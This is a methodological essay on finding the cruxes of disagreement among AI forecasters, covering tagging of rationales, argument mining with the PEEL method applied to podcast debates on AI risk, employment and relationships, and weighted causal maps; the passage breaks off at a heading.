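| Driver | High forecasters citing it | Low forecasters citing it | Everyone citing it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| B | 25% | 5% | 15% | 20 points |

In total, 120 people cite driver A and 30 cite driver B. Half of the people who cite A are high forecasters and half are low forecasters, so knowing that someone cited A doesn't help predict their forecast. Of the 30 who cite B, 25 (83%) are high forecasters, so on this evidence only B is a candidate crux.

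Slow adoption may resemble driver A. Karger and colleagues published three example rationales from people with high growth forecasts, and in two of them the forecaster says AI will take time to spread through the economy. A language model picked the examples for their quality, so they are not a random sample, but they show that a forecaster can expect both slow adoption and high growth.

Even B needs a further test. Seventy-five of the high forecasters never mentioned it, so they may have reached their forecasts for other reasons. Mentioning B may also be a sign of some other belief, as mentioning extinction seems to be in the growth forecasts. Or high forecasters may have written longer rationales and so mentioned more reasons of every kind.

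People may also disagree strongly about B even when it has little influence on their forecasts, as FRI's participants did about mandatory testing of AI models. Conditional forecasts would show how much B influences them.

In small samples, a difference like the one for B could also be due to chance. When Karger and colleagues sorted growth forecasts to choose their examples, they had 17 in the high group, 14 in the low group and 68 in between. In groups of that size, a driver like B might appear in 4 of the 17 high rationales (24%) and 1 of the 14 low ones (7%). If the five people who cited it were scattered at random among the 31, at least four would be in the high group about 23% of the time:

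[C(17,4) × C(14,1) + C(17,5)] / C(31,5) = 39,508 / 169,911 ≈ 0.23,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. An analyst who compares twenty drivers in groups this small should expect to find a few such differences even if the groups have the same reasons.

### What tagging leaves out

Driver A could still contain a hidden crux if people hold the same belief to different degrees. One economist, who forecast 3.5% growth, wrote that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity but that AI would not take that long. Someone with a low forecast might cite the same history and expect AI to take just as long. Both would get the tag "slow adoption", so the count would show no difference between them even if they disagreed precisely about the speed of adoption. Separate tags for "years" and "decades" would help show that difference.

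Some forecasters put numbers on their reasons, and coders can record those numbers. In a rationale about labour-force participation, one superforecaster estimated that demographic change lowers it by 0.2 percentage points a year, and that AI would lower it by another 0.3 if AI progress was slow or 0.5 if it was moderate. A simple count of reasons would treat demographics and AI as equally important to this forecast.

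Tags also need to record whether a reason pushes the forecast up or down, because forecasters can cite the same factor for opposite conclusions. In the electricity forecasts LEAP collected, low forecasters commonly expected more efficient chips to limit consumption, while high forecasters argued that efficiency makes computing cheaper, so companies will do more of it. In the forecasts about AI-discovered drugs, a few people with high numbers expected the US government to speed up drug approval, while several with low numbers cited the disruption the same government had caused at the regulator.

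Another LEAP question asked what percentage of scientific papers in three fields would count as "AI-engaged" in 2030, judging by their abstracts. Many forecasters gave low numbers because they thought AI would become so common that scientists would stop mentioning it. A coder who tagged this reason as "widespread use of AI" and assumed that it raised the forecast would have the effect backwards. Coders can avoid most such mistakes by recording whether each driver raises or lowers the forecast, but they have to read the question carefully as well as the rationale.

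A list of tags also leaves out how reasons depend on each other. If AI would add 2 percentage points to annual growth once everyone used it, that gain would fall by 1 point if AI reached only half of the economy. If AI would add only 0.2 points, the gain would fall by just 0.1. Slow adoption therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects powerful AI. One of the experts whom Murphy and colleagues quote similarly argued that faster progress elsewhere makes bottlenecks more important, just as a blockage in the Suez Canal becomes more costly as global shipping grows. Separate tags for "fast AI progress" and "bottlenecks" would record a reason for higher growth and a reason for lower growth, but not the connection between them.

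The hardest reasons to count are those that writers consider too obvious to mention. One economist explained that they had left major wars, pandemics and climate disasters out of their 2030 forecast because such events seemed unlikely. Other forecasters probably assumed the same without writing it down. In the Millennium Prize rationales, most high forecasters didn't discuss how rarely anyone solves such problems. They may not have known, may have thought that AI made the record irrelevant, or may have taken it into account without mentioning it. Coders would record no tag in any of these cases. The same uncertainty applies to driver B in the table. If all 100 low forecasters accept B but only five thought it worth writing down, the two groups might not disagree about it at all.

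## Extracting premises and finding where opposing arguments part

Tags record which reasons a forecaster gave, but not how those reasons are connected. In argument mining, a branch of computational linguistics, researchers try to recover that structure by identifying which statements are claims, which are premises, and which of them support or attack each other. They can then compare two arguments premise by premise and look for where the arguments diverge.

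### Claims, premises and links

A rationale might read: "AI won't raise growth much by 2030. Factories took decades to adopt electricity. But companies can sign up for AI in minutes." The first sentence is the claim. The second is a premise that supports it, and the third attacks the argument by suggesting that AI will spread faster than electricity did.

*ArgBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, describes the traditional way to extract arguments from text. A program first picks out the stretches of text that belong to an argument and labels each one, for instance as a claim or a premise. It then decides which pairs are related and whether one supports or attacks the other.

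In the example, the history of factories supports the claim only if AI will spread about as slowly as electricity did. The writer never states this premise, although the third sentence attacks it. A program that links only written sentences therefore has no correct target for the attack. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme, and most rationales contain some.

Researchers began to automate this work around 2010. According to *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), they first used neural networks and statistical classifiers called support vector machines, and later BERT and similar language models. These programs learn from texts that people have labelled by hand, and may not work well on other texts. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) argues that state-of-the-art models learn the datasets they are trained on rather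 than how to recognize arguments.

Large language models can work from written instructions instead. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) describes tests on European Parliament debates in which large reasoning models without special training did better on new data than smaller models trained for the task. But *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) notes that large models also have systematic weaknesses: their answers depend on the wording of the prompt, they have trouble detecting implicit criticism, and they sometimes match an argument to the wrong claim.

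People also find the task hard. Three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments from the parliamentary debates as support, attack or neither. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when coders always agree, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. If experts disagree that often about whether one statement supports another, their labels are not a firm standard for judging a program.

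### Tying arguments to a probability

Links of support and attack don't show how much a premise should change a forecast. Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, designed a debating system that connects the two. A group starts from an agreed base rate, and somebody proposes a new forecast, usually with some evidence. Others argue that the proposal is too low or too high, and add points for and against those arguments. Each participant then votes on the supporting and opposing points, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). Nobody votes directly on whether the forecast should rise or fall. The system works that out from the votes, giving each "too low" or "too high" argument a strength of

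0.5 + 0.5 × (support − opposition).

One example in the paper is whether organisers would cancel or postpone the Tokyo 2020 Olympics. Someone proposes 75%, citing a poll in which 80% of the Japanese public wanted the games cancelled. There are two arguments that 75% is too high: the authorities will ignore public opinion, and the poll comes from an unreliable source. Suppose a participant, Alice, rejects both objections to the first argument, which leaves that argument at 0.5. She fully accepts that the pollster has a poor record, which raises the second argument to 1. The average of the two is 0.75.

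The only argument that 75% is too low is that opposition parties will use the poll to push for cancellation. Alice fully accepts the objection that the government is strong enough to resist, and gives 0.5 to a supporting point about anti-government feeling online. The argument therefore has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.25. Subtracting the average for "too high" leaves 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so Alice must forecast less than 75%, but no less than half that, 37.5%. If she enters 80%, the system blocks her forecast until she changes it, changes her votes or adds an argument. Adding an argument is useful to anyone studying rationales because it makes her write down a reason she had left out.

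The votes also point to candidate cruxes. If Bob agrees with Alice about everything except the pollster's record, which he rejects as an argument, his score is −0.25 and his forecast can go no lower than about 56%. But the score only limits the range of forecasts, so Alice and Bob could both choose 70%, and their disagreement about the pollster would then have made no difference to their forecasts.

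Irwin and colleagues tested the system by replaying four old debates from Good Judgment Open, which contained 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments by 242 users. These users had never voted on arguments, so software inferred votes from their comments and entered 0.5 wherever a user had not mentioned an argument. The system blocked 82% of the forecasts and replaced each with the nearest one it allowed. Group accuracy improved in three debates and worsened in the other. The simple average of the paper's four Brier scores fell only from 0.217 to 0.214, which is hard to reconcile with the 33% average improvement it reports.

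More than half of the violations were for moving too far from the proposed forecast. People may have forecast more boldly than their reasons justified, but missing votes could produce the same result, because a user with few recorded opinions will often get a score near zero, which allows only a small change from the proposed forecast. A test in which people cast their own votes would be more informative. The same research group has since turned to language models. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), which presents an interactive system for this kind of reasoning, cites a 2026 paper by Gorur, Rago and Toni on using several models and structured arguments to make forecasts.

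### How PEEL extracts an argument

PEEL (Premise Extraction using Ensemble of LLMs) works on ordinary speech, so nobody has to organise their arguments in advance. Koçak and colleagues built it for their study of AI debates, revised in September 2026, and applied it to 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast's interviews often last two or three hours.

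Two "worker" models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, do each task separately. A third model, the "integrator" (OpenAI's GPT-4.1), compares their answers with the source and makes the final decision, which may match both workers, one of them or neither.

To summarise each guest's views on AI, GPT-4.1 divides the transcript into segments of 10 to 20 minutes, the workers summarise the guest's side of each segment, and GPT-4.1 combines the results. The workers then identify the guest's conclusions in the combined summary and list the premises behind each one. They mark every premise as explicit or implicit and assign it to one of the study's five types.

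| Type | What the premise asserts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current fact | Something is or was the case | Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine (Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
| Causal claim | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | Gradual progress lets developers add guardrails as they go (LeCun) |
| Definition | What a term covers or what something amounts to | Permanent control of superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) |
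| Evaluation | Something is good or bad | Polarisation and unequal education are serious harms (Dalio) |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI. The last example comes from the investor Ray Dalio because PEEL extracted no evaluation from LeCun's or Yampolskiy's argument.

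Three operators connect the premises. Implication (=>) means one premise leads to another, and combination (+) means several premises count together. Evaluation (^) marks a step from a description to a judgement of it, such as from "automation widens gaps in education" to "that is a serious harm". A separate program checks that every premise connects to a conclusion and sends faulty output back to the models to fix.

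The models supply implicit premises on the assumption that the speaker is trying to be coherent. Yampolskiy argued that guaranteeing safety forever would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. That comparison suggests a guarantee would be difficult, but he concluded that it was impossible. PEEL fills the gap with the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. This is reasonable, but the premise that nobody ever will would also fit. It would support the conclusion more directly, though it is a forecast rather than a fact.

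Across the whole podcast, PEEL produced 2,597 chains of reasoning, with a median of five premises each. To check them, two doctoral students learned the premise types and extracted arguments from 30 summaries themselves. They found errors in an early version of PEEL's output, including premises that differed from the summaries. They then reviewed 200 chains from the final version, found no invented content, and accepted 196 without reservation.

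That is a good result for one stage of the process. The students compared the chains with model-written summaries, so they could not detect anything the summaries had lost or distorted. Accepting a plausible chain is also easier than producing the same one independently. One student, reading the summary for the AI researcher Andrew Ng, had listed a separate conclusion that AI would increase inequality. PEEL had made this a premise of another conclusion, that talk of aligning very advanced AI is a distraction. The student considered both versions reasonable, but the choice matters later because PEEL pairs speakers by their conclusions.

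### Comparing LeCun with Yampolskiy

The models next sorted conclusions by topic and attitude. On existential risk, they classified 87 conclusions as optimistic and 106 as pessimistic, which makes 87 × 106 = 9,222 possible pairs. Koçak and colleagues removed 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, leaving 9,182.

The models then assessed whether one person could hold both conclusions in each pair. If so, the pair did not count as a disagreement, however different the speakers sounded. The models classified 7,526 pairs (82%) as disagreements. In one of these, LeCun concluded that the risks are overstated and manageable through gradual development and countermeasures, while Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

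For each of these pairs, the models looked for divergences, meaning premises that make incompatible claims about the same thing. Two statements about what might happen don't count if both could be true. The models found 19,499 divergences in 7,477 pairs, or about 2.6 per pair, and none in the other 49.

Finally, they separated root divergences from derivative ones by asking whether a conflict would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A pair can have several roots. LeCun and Yampolskiy have seven divergences, of which the models classified three as roots:

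- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast);
- whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones and so make failures recoverable (a causal claim);
- whether the historical pattern, in which people develop countermeasures to new technologies, applies to a risk that allows no second chance (a fact).

The models treated the other four as consequences of the first. Three of them concern whether developers can perfect guardrails by trial and error, whether anyone can verify that an AI will obey, and whether better AI is automatically safer. The fourth is whether AI is more like a jet engine, which engineers made safe over decades, or a perpetual motion machine.

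This account of the dispute is much clearer than a transcript, but parts of it are doubtful. LeCun forecasts gradual progress, and Yampolskiy forecasts that systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, but both could happen. The conflict appears only in the models' description of the divergence, which adds that self-modification would make permanent control impossible. Yampolskiy's point about bugs doesn't seem to depend on speed, since slowly developed software has bugs too, so the dispute about guardrails could be a separate root. The other two roots may be the same one, because in both of them LeCun's view is set against Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance.

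Even the two conclusions may be compatible. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, yet most people consider flying safe. A forecaster could agree with Yampolskiy that a permanent guarantee is impossible and still put extinction by 2100 at 0.1%. LeCun and Yampolskiy may partly be answering different questions, with LeCun addressing how large the risk is and Yampolskiy addressing whether anyone can rule it out.

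Koçak and colleagues' figures on how often the models agreed suggest that such doubts apply to other pairs too. In the existential-risk debate, all three models agreed on whether the conclusions conflicted in 86.4% of pairs. Both workers found the same divergence 74.2% of the time, but located it in exactly the same premises only 59.9% of the time. Both matched the final classification of roots and derivatives in 72.5% of cases. These figures measure consistency between models, which can share a mistake.

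### What the three debates are about

Koçak and colleagues repeated the analysis for debates about AI and employment, and about AI and human relationships. For each type of premise, they compared its share of root divergences with its share of all premises, the baseline.

| Type | Existential risk: roots (baseline) | Employment: roots (baseline) | Relationships: roots (baseline) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
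| Causal claim | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluation | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Speakers on existential risk cite facts more often than any other type of premise, but causes and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the points where their arguments diverge. In the employment debate, forecasts alone account for nearly half. The economist Paul Krugman said that robots were not taking all our jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected job losses to increase rapidly after about five years. Much of that debate is about whether AI will create many jobs as well as destroy many, as earlier technologies did.

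In the relationship debate, only 265 of 1,030 pairs (26%) conflict, compared with 869 of 2,358 (37%) for employment, so optimists and pessimists are often talking about separate things. Values also matter more in the conflicts that do occur. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes a companion chatbot, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her figures, but preferred real human contact and thought replacing it was undesirable. All three of their divergences are evaluative, so better data on users' moods would not remove them.

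Each conclusion appears in many pairs, so the 7,477 pairs contain far less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Treating them as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 12.4 percentage points for the excess of causal roots in the existential-risk debate. Koçak and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random samples of the conclusions and recalculated the excess, which gave an interval of 6.4 to 16.9 points. Even that may be too narrow, because one guest can contribute several conclusions. The relationship debate has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and its excesses of evaluative and definitional roots could both be due to chance.

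The researchers also had the models group arguments that rely on the same causal mechanism. This produced 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic mechanisms for existential risk. The most common, given by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity. Only two speakers argued that gradual development will let people build in controls, a claim central to LeCun's argument. A claim at the root of one famous disagreement may therefore be rare in the debate as a whole.

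Koçak and colleagues then matched the two sides' mechanisms by hand and summarised the existential-risk debate as a disagreement over whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate (design) or a process that will surprise them (emergence). The summary is helpful, but it depends on how the researchers read the lists. Another team could have chosen speed, or the number of competing AI systems, as the main theme.

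### How much the baseline can show

The baseline assumes that no type of premise is especially contentious, so conflicts arise in proportion to how often each type appears. For each pair of arguments, the researchers divide the number of premises of a given type by the total number of premises in both arguments, then average the results over all pairs.

LeCun's argument has 15 premises and Yampolskiy's has 8. Of these 23 premises, 12 are factual claims (52%), 7 are causal claims (30%), 3 are forecasts (13%) and 1 is a definition (4%). Their disagreement has one factual, one causal and one forecast root, or 33% each. Factual claims therefore make up a smaller share of the roots than of the premises, by 19 points, while the share is 20 points larger for forecasts and 3 points larger for causal claims.

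People often cite facts because they expect everyone to accept them, which is one reason facts fall short of their baseline. For example, Yampolskiy builds on the fact that perpetual motion is impossible, which LeCun has no reason to dispute. Other facts can't produce a conflict because the opponent never discusses the subject. Three of LeCun's factual premises are about biological and chemical weapons, which Yampolskiy's argument doesn't mention. Leaving them out lowers the factual baseline for this pair from 52% to 45%. A fairer baseline would count only premises on subjects that both speakers address.

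A further difficulty is that the baseline counts types of premise while the results count types of conflict, and the two don't always correspond. The models label the conflict between LeCun's causal claim about good AI systems and Yampolskiy's factual premise about second chances as causal. They also label the dispute over jet engines and perpetual motion as causal, although none of the premises involved is causal.

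Suppose each side's premise in a conflict has a 38.6% chance of being factual, and the models call a conflict factual only when both premises are. About 15% of conflicts would then be factual by chance (0.386 × 0.386 ≈ 0.15), so the observed 19% for existential risk would be higher than expected rather than much lower. The same calculation gives 11% for employment and 12% for relationships, where the observed shares of 7.5% and 6.9% would still be low. The models don't follow so strict a rule, since they labelled at least one conflict between a forecast and a fact as factual. But the calculation shows that the shortage of factual conflicts about existential risk depends heavily on how the models label conflicts in which only one premise is factual.

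Koçak and colleagues argue that their comparisons between debates don't depend on the absolute baseline, and that the baseline doesn't impose the same ranking on every debate, since forecasts exceed it for existential risk and employment but not for relationships. That is a good defence of the contrast between employment, where forecasts are 47.8% of roots, and relationships, where they are 10.7%, but a weaker defence of the claim that facts are unusually uncontroversial within a single debate. The finding that two-thirds of the roots in the existential-risk debate are causal claims or forecasts doesn't depend on a baseline, though it does depend on accurate labels.

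Some labels are hard to assign even in principle. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that arguments for existential risk are untestable, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees. In one comparison, the models labelled this dispute factual. In another, Andreessen's objection was that the arguments are untestable and contradictory, and the researchers changed its label to evaluative because the original fitted none of the five types. They acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Forecasters often disagree about evidence, for example when one of them gives little weight to any argument without a historical precedent.

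An earlier version of the study, which used older models and covered only existential risk and employment, also reported that definitional roots were markedly more common than expected. In the revised version, they are below their baseline in both debates. The finding about causes and forecasts held when the models and prompts changed, which is a reason to trust it more.

### Values that nobody mentions

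Koçak and colleagues conclude that people in these debates disagree less about what is desirable than about what will happen and why. One objection is that speakers leave their values unstated, so an analysis of their words would miss conflicts between those values.

The researchers answer that PEEL recovers implicit premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises it found were implicit, so the comparison does include unstated values. They add that opponents in FRI's adversarial collaboration had months to discover a moral disagreement, yet that project also traced their dispute to forecasts and causal beliefs.

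The first answer is only partly convincing, as a dispute between Dalio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, shows. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Altman thinks the transition is no cause for concern, while Dalio calls for an emergency plan. PEEL finds four roots of this disagreement, and three of them each depend on a premise that Dalio did not state: that polarisation is a serious harm, that harm to many people calls for emergency action even if the average person benefits, and that the problem will not correct itself.

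These additions are all plausible. But Dalio also said that automation would accelerate, and he may have wanted an emergency plan because he expected the harm to grow quickly, not because he held a principle about people who lose out. The missing premise would then be a forecast. The text fits both readings, so whether the dispute counts as one about values depends partly on which premise the models add.

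There may also be a bias in the other direction. In earlier experiments with short written disputes, language models identified the source of a conflict nearly as well as people did but attributed too many conflicts to causal beliefs. PEEL's use of several models and opportunities to report no conflict might reduce that tendency, but neither directly tests for it.

The coherence assumption also lets the models recover only the values that an argument needs, not those that led the speaker to choose that argument over another. LeCun and Yampolskiy may weigh the benefits of AI against a small chance of extinction quite differently, but each chain would be complete without stating this difference. This limit matters less for forecasts than when analysts use the same map to explain disagreements about policy.

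### From a root divergence to a crux

The models look for root divergences, which are conflicts that, if settled, would remove other conflicts in the text. A root divergence is only a candidate crux. To confirm it, researchers have to check whether settling it would bring two forecasts closer together, and the podcast guests mostly don't give forecasts precise enough for that.

Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 10% chance that safety measures will fall behind AI, and a 1% chance that a rogue system would then defeat all the others. If catastrophe requires both, the optimist puts its probability at 0.1%. A pessimist who gives 90% to each step puts it at 81%. If safety measures did fall behind, the optimist would rise only to 1% and the pessimist to 90%, widening the gap from about 81 points to 89. If safety measures kept up, both would fall to zero and the gap would close. The root divergence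 in their arguments is the same in either case, so a reader needs their probabilities to see how each outcome would change the gap and how likely each outcome is.

The podcast's long time span is another complication. Dalio spoke in 2019 and Altman in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Koçak and colleagues see the long span as an advantage because it shows how the debate developed, and they note that the guests are easier to compare because a single host raises similar themes. But they also found that the odds of a conclusion being pessimistic were about 47% higher after ChatGPT's release. If we pair optimists with pessimists, the optimists will therefore tend to have spoken earlier. Some of their disagreements may reflect what each could have known at the time, and might disappear if both answered today.

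Forecast rationales avoid several of these problems. Everyone answers the same question at about the same time, and each rationale comes with a numerical forecast. But rationales are much shorter than interviews, so the models would have to supply more of the premises from less context. The researchers say that PEEL's prompts are tuned to their models and to the podcast, and that anyone who applies PEEL elsewhere should repeat the cycle of testing and revision.

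The test for incompatible premises would need to change as well. One forecaster may write that AI progress could stall, and another that it could continue. Both statements can be true, so PEEL would record no divergence. Yet the first may think a stall is 70% likely and the second 10%, which alone could explain why their forecasts differ. Analysts would have to extract how likely each writer thinks a premise is, or ask the writers directly.

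## Drawing causal maps from text

PEEL sorts premises into five types, including causal claims. Causal mapping, an older technique, keeps only these claims and joins them in a diagram. Each concept becomes a point, and an arrow marked plus or minus runs from each cause to its effect. An analyst can then follow one forecaster's reasoning through several steps and see which steps another forecaster leaves out.

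### From sentences to arrows

The classic coding rules come from Robert Axelrod's *Structure of Decision* (1976). Axelrod and his co-authors wanted to know whether policymakers act in line with their stated beliefs, so they needed a way to extract those beliefs from documents, such as the deliberations of a British government committee in 1918. They called the result a cognitive map.

Coders reduce every causal statement to a cause, a link and an effect. The link is positive if more of the cause produces more of the effect, negative if more of the cause produces less of the effect, and neutral if the cause makes no difference. Coders record "Licensing would rein in reckless AI companies" as a negative link from licensing to reckless development. They record "Without licensing, companies will cut corners" the same way, because it also implies that licensing reduces recklessness.

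Causal Map, a company that makes software for this work, illustrates the convention with two remarks. One person was eating less and felt lethargic, and another started to eat properly and felt livelier. Most coding methods would turn both remarks into an arrow from "amount eaten" to "energy level", which shows how the two quantities are related but not how much either person ate. Mapping forecast rationales loses the same kind of information. Two people can draw the same arrow from AI capability to risk even if one expects capability to stall and the other expects it to rise sharply, so forecasts of 0.1% and 20% can have identical maps.

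After coding the sentences, the analyst merges arrows that share a cause and an effect. Axelrod's book does not fully explain how to do this, which matters when a writer makes conflicting statements about the same link. People may also describe the same concept in opposite terms. In a Dutch study of a merger between two inspection agencies, some employees told interviewers that their responsibility had decreased, while others said that control over them had increased. The researchers checked and found that both groups were describing the same change. An analyst who merges such concepts has to reverse the sign of every arrow attached to one of them.

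### An example with two forecasters

Suppose Maya writes: "More capable AI makes a catastrophe more likely. But it will also produce warning signs, which will lead to stronger safeguards, and those lower the risk." Tom writes: "More capable AI makes a catastrophe more likely. Stronger safeguards would lower the risk."

A map can also take the form of a matrix, with a row for each cause and a column for each effect. This is Maya's:

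| Cause | Capability | Warning signs | Safeguards | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Warning signs | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tom's has only two links:

| Cause | Capability | Warning signs | Safeguards | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Warning signs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
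| Safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The analyst finds the sign of an indirect effect by multiplying the signs along the path. The result is negative if the path has an odd number of negative links and positive otherwise. Maya's path from capability through warning signs and safeguards to risk gives (+1) × (+1) × (−1) = −1. Matrix multiplication does this for all paths at once. The square of the matrix contains the paths with two links, and the cube contains those with three. The only nonzero entry in the cube of Maya's matrix is the −1 from capability to risk.

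Maya therefore believes that capability raises risk directly and lowers it indirectly. The two paths add up to 1 − 1 = 0 because they have opposite signs. Signs alone can't show which path is stronger, so the zero doesn't mean that she expects no effect. Tom's map has no such conflict, because in it capability raises risk and nothing about AI progress leads to better safeguards.

The missing path is the candidate crux. Tom agrees that safeguards lower risk, so the disagreement may be about two earlier links: whether AI will produce warning signs before a catastrophe, and whether people would respond to them by strengthening safeguards. An analyst should ask about each link separately, because Tom could accept the first and doubt the second, for instance if he expects companies to explain each failure away.

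Tom may also believe in the whole path and not have mentioned it, and the only reliable way to find out is to ask him. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, speakers left 32.3% of causal premises implicit, compared with 9.1% of factual ones. Those figures count only premises that the models classified as necessary to an argument. A side effect such as Maya's warning signs is even easier to leave out, because Tom's argument is complete without it.

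### Adding weights

Weights can settle which of Maya's two paths is stronger. Suppose that, on a scale from −1 to 1, she gives +0.6 to the direct link from capability to risk, +0.8 to the link from capability to warning signs, +0.7 to the link from warning signs to safeguards and −0.9 to the link from safeguards to risk. Septer, Dijkstra and Stokman (2012), in *Detecting and measuring crucial differences between cognitive maps*, the study of the Dutch merger, multiply the weights along each path. Maya's indirect path comes to

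0.8 × 0.7 × (−0.9) = −0.504.

Adding the direct effect gives a total of 0.6 − 0.504 = +0.096, so capability raises risk slightly. If she thought warning signs would strengthen safeguards by +0.9 instead of +0.7, the total would be −0.048, and capability would lower risk.

The result also depends on the rule for combining weights. Some researchers treat a path as only as strong as its weakest link. Under that rule, Maya's indirect path has a strength of 0.7, which outweighs the direct path's 0.6, so capability lowers risk in her map even with her original weights. Septer and colleagues object that this rule ignores most of the information in a path, since one with a strong, a moderate and a weak link would count the same as one with three weak links.

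Weights also show when an apparent crux can't matter. The typical participant's forecast in FRI's project did not depend on mandatory testing of AI models, so on that participant's map the link from testing rules to risk would have a weight close to zero, as would every path that includes it.

Maps with weights of this kind are often called fuzzy cognitive maps. Bart Kosko introduced them in 1986 with an example he had drawn from a newspaper column by Henry Kissinger on peace in the Middle East. They can include feedback loops, in which an effect acts back on its cause, and an analyst can run them forward in time. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, give the usual rule. If *Cᵢ*(*t*) is the activity of concept *i* at step *t* and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the arrow from *i* to *j*, then

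*Cⱼ*(*t* + 1) = Φ(Σᵢ *Cᵢ*(*t*) *wᵢⱼ*),

where Φ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The map may settle into a fixed state, repeat a cycle or never form a pattern.

In the simplest version, Φ turns a concept on if its total input is positive and off otherwise. Suppose we hold capability on and start with everything else off. In Maya's map, warning signs and risk turn on at the first step, and safeguards turn on at the second. At the third, the total input to risk is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so risk turns off and stays off. In Tom's map, risk turns on and never turns off. This calculation suggests that Maya expects danger to rise and then fall, although multiplying the same weights along the paths gave a small overall increase. The results also can't be read as a forecast, since "off" doesn't mean that the probability of catastrophe is zero.

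Forecasters rarely supply weights, so Panda and colleagues have a language model infer them from the author's verbs. But a writer who chooses "may lead to" over "leads to" could be doubting the link or just being polite. For Maya, the sign of the total effect depends on a difference of only 0.2, so it would be better to ask her directly whether faster progress would raise or lower her forecast.

### Measuring how far apart two maps are

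A simple way to summarise a single map is to find its central concepts, the ones with the most arrows in and out. To compare two maps, an analyst can count the arrows that differ. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, use a measure called structural Hamming distance to compare a model's map with an expert's. Applied to two people, the normalised version is

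*d* = (arrows only in one person's map + arrows that point in opposite directions) / *n*(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of concepts in the two maps together and *n*(*n* − 1) is the number of arrows that could exist between them. Maya and Tom differ on two arrows out of a possible 12, so *d* ≈ 0.17.

This measure can mislead because most maps contain few of the possible arrows. If two forecasters mention ten concepts between them and draw four arrows each, with none in common, their distance is only 8/90 ≈ 0.09. They would look closer than Maya and Tom, who share half of their arrows. Dividing instead by the number of distinct arrows the two people drew avoids this, giving 1 for the pair with nothing in common and 0.5 for Maya and Tom. Neither version accounts for signs. A third forecaster who drew the same arrows as Maya, but thought that false alarms would weaken safeguards by making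 people complacent, would be at distance zero from her.

Septer and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that such distances treat all differences as equally important. They wanted to know which difference, if resolved, would do most to bring people's attitudes together. After interviewing 10 employees of the merged agency, they drew up a questionnaire with eight concepts and 22 possible links, and asked staff to rate each link from −3 to +3. They then calculated the total effect that each of 94 employees expected the merger to have on four goals, such as productivity and job satisfaction. These totals correlated at 0.57 with how favourable people were to the merger, so the maps captured a good part of their attitudes but far from all.

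Next, the researchers took one link at a time, replaced everybody's rating with the group's average, and recalculated how much the totals varied. Agreement about the merger's effect on responsibility would have reduced the variance by 58%. Agreement about whether employees' new tasks affected collaboration would have reduced it by 31%, the second-largest amount, even though employees disagreed more about six other links. The merger's direct effect on job satisfaction was the third most disputed link, but agreement on it would have reduced the variance by only 8%. A disagreement matters more when the link lies on many paths to the goals and the other links on those paths are strong.

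Resolving two disagreements together can also reduce variance much more than resolving either alone. Agreement about the merger's effect on collaboration would have reduced the variance by 9%, and agreement on job satisfaction by about as much. Agreement on both would have reduced it by 63%, but a search for a single crux would have missed them. This can happen when people's differences on two links tend to cancel out, because settling only one leaves the other with nothing to offset it.

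Like VOD, the method estimates what would happen to the gap if people settled a question. But Septer and colleagues assume that everyone would move to the group's average, whereas evidence about AI might prove one side right. Their calculation also works only for maps without loops. For forecasting research, the questionnaire's most useful feature is probably that everyone answered questions about the same links, so a zero means that the employee thinks there is no effect, and anyone who isn't sure can say so. Researchers could do the same with AI forecasts by listing the links in a sample of rationales and asking every forecaster to rate each one.

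### Finding factions

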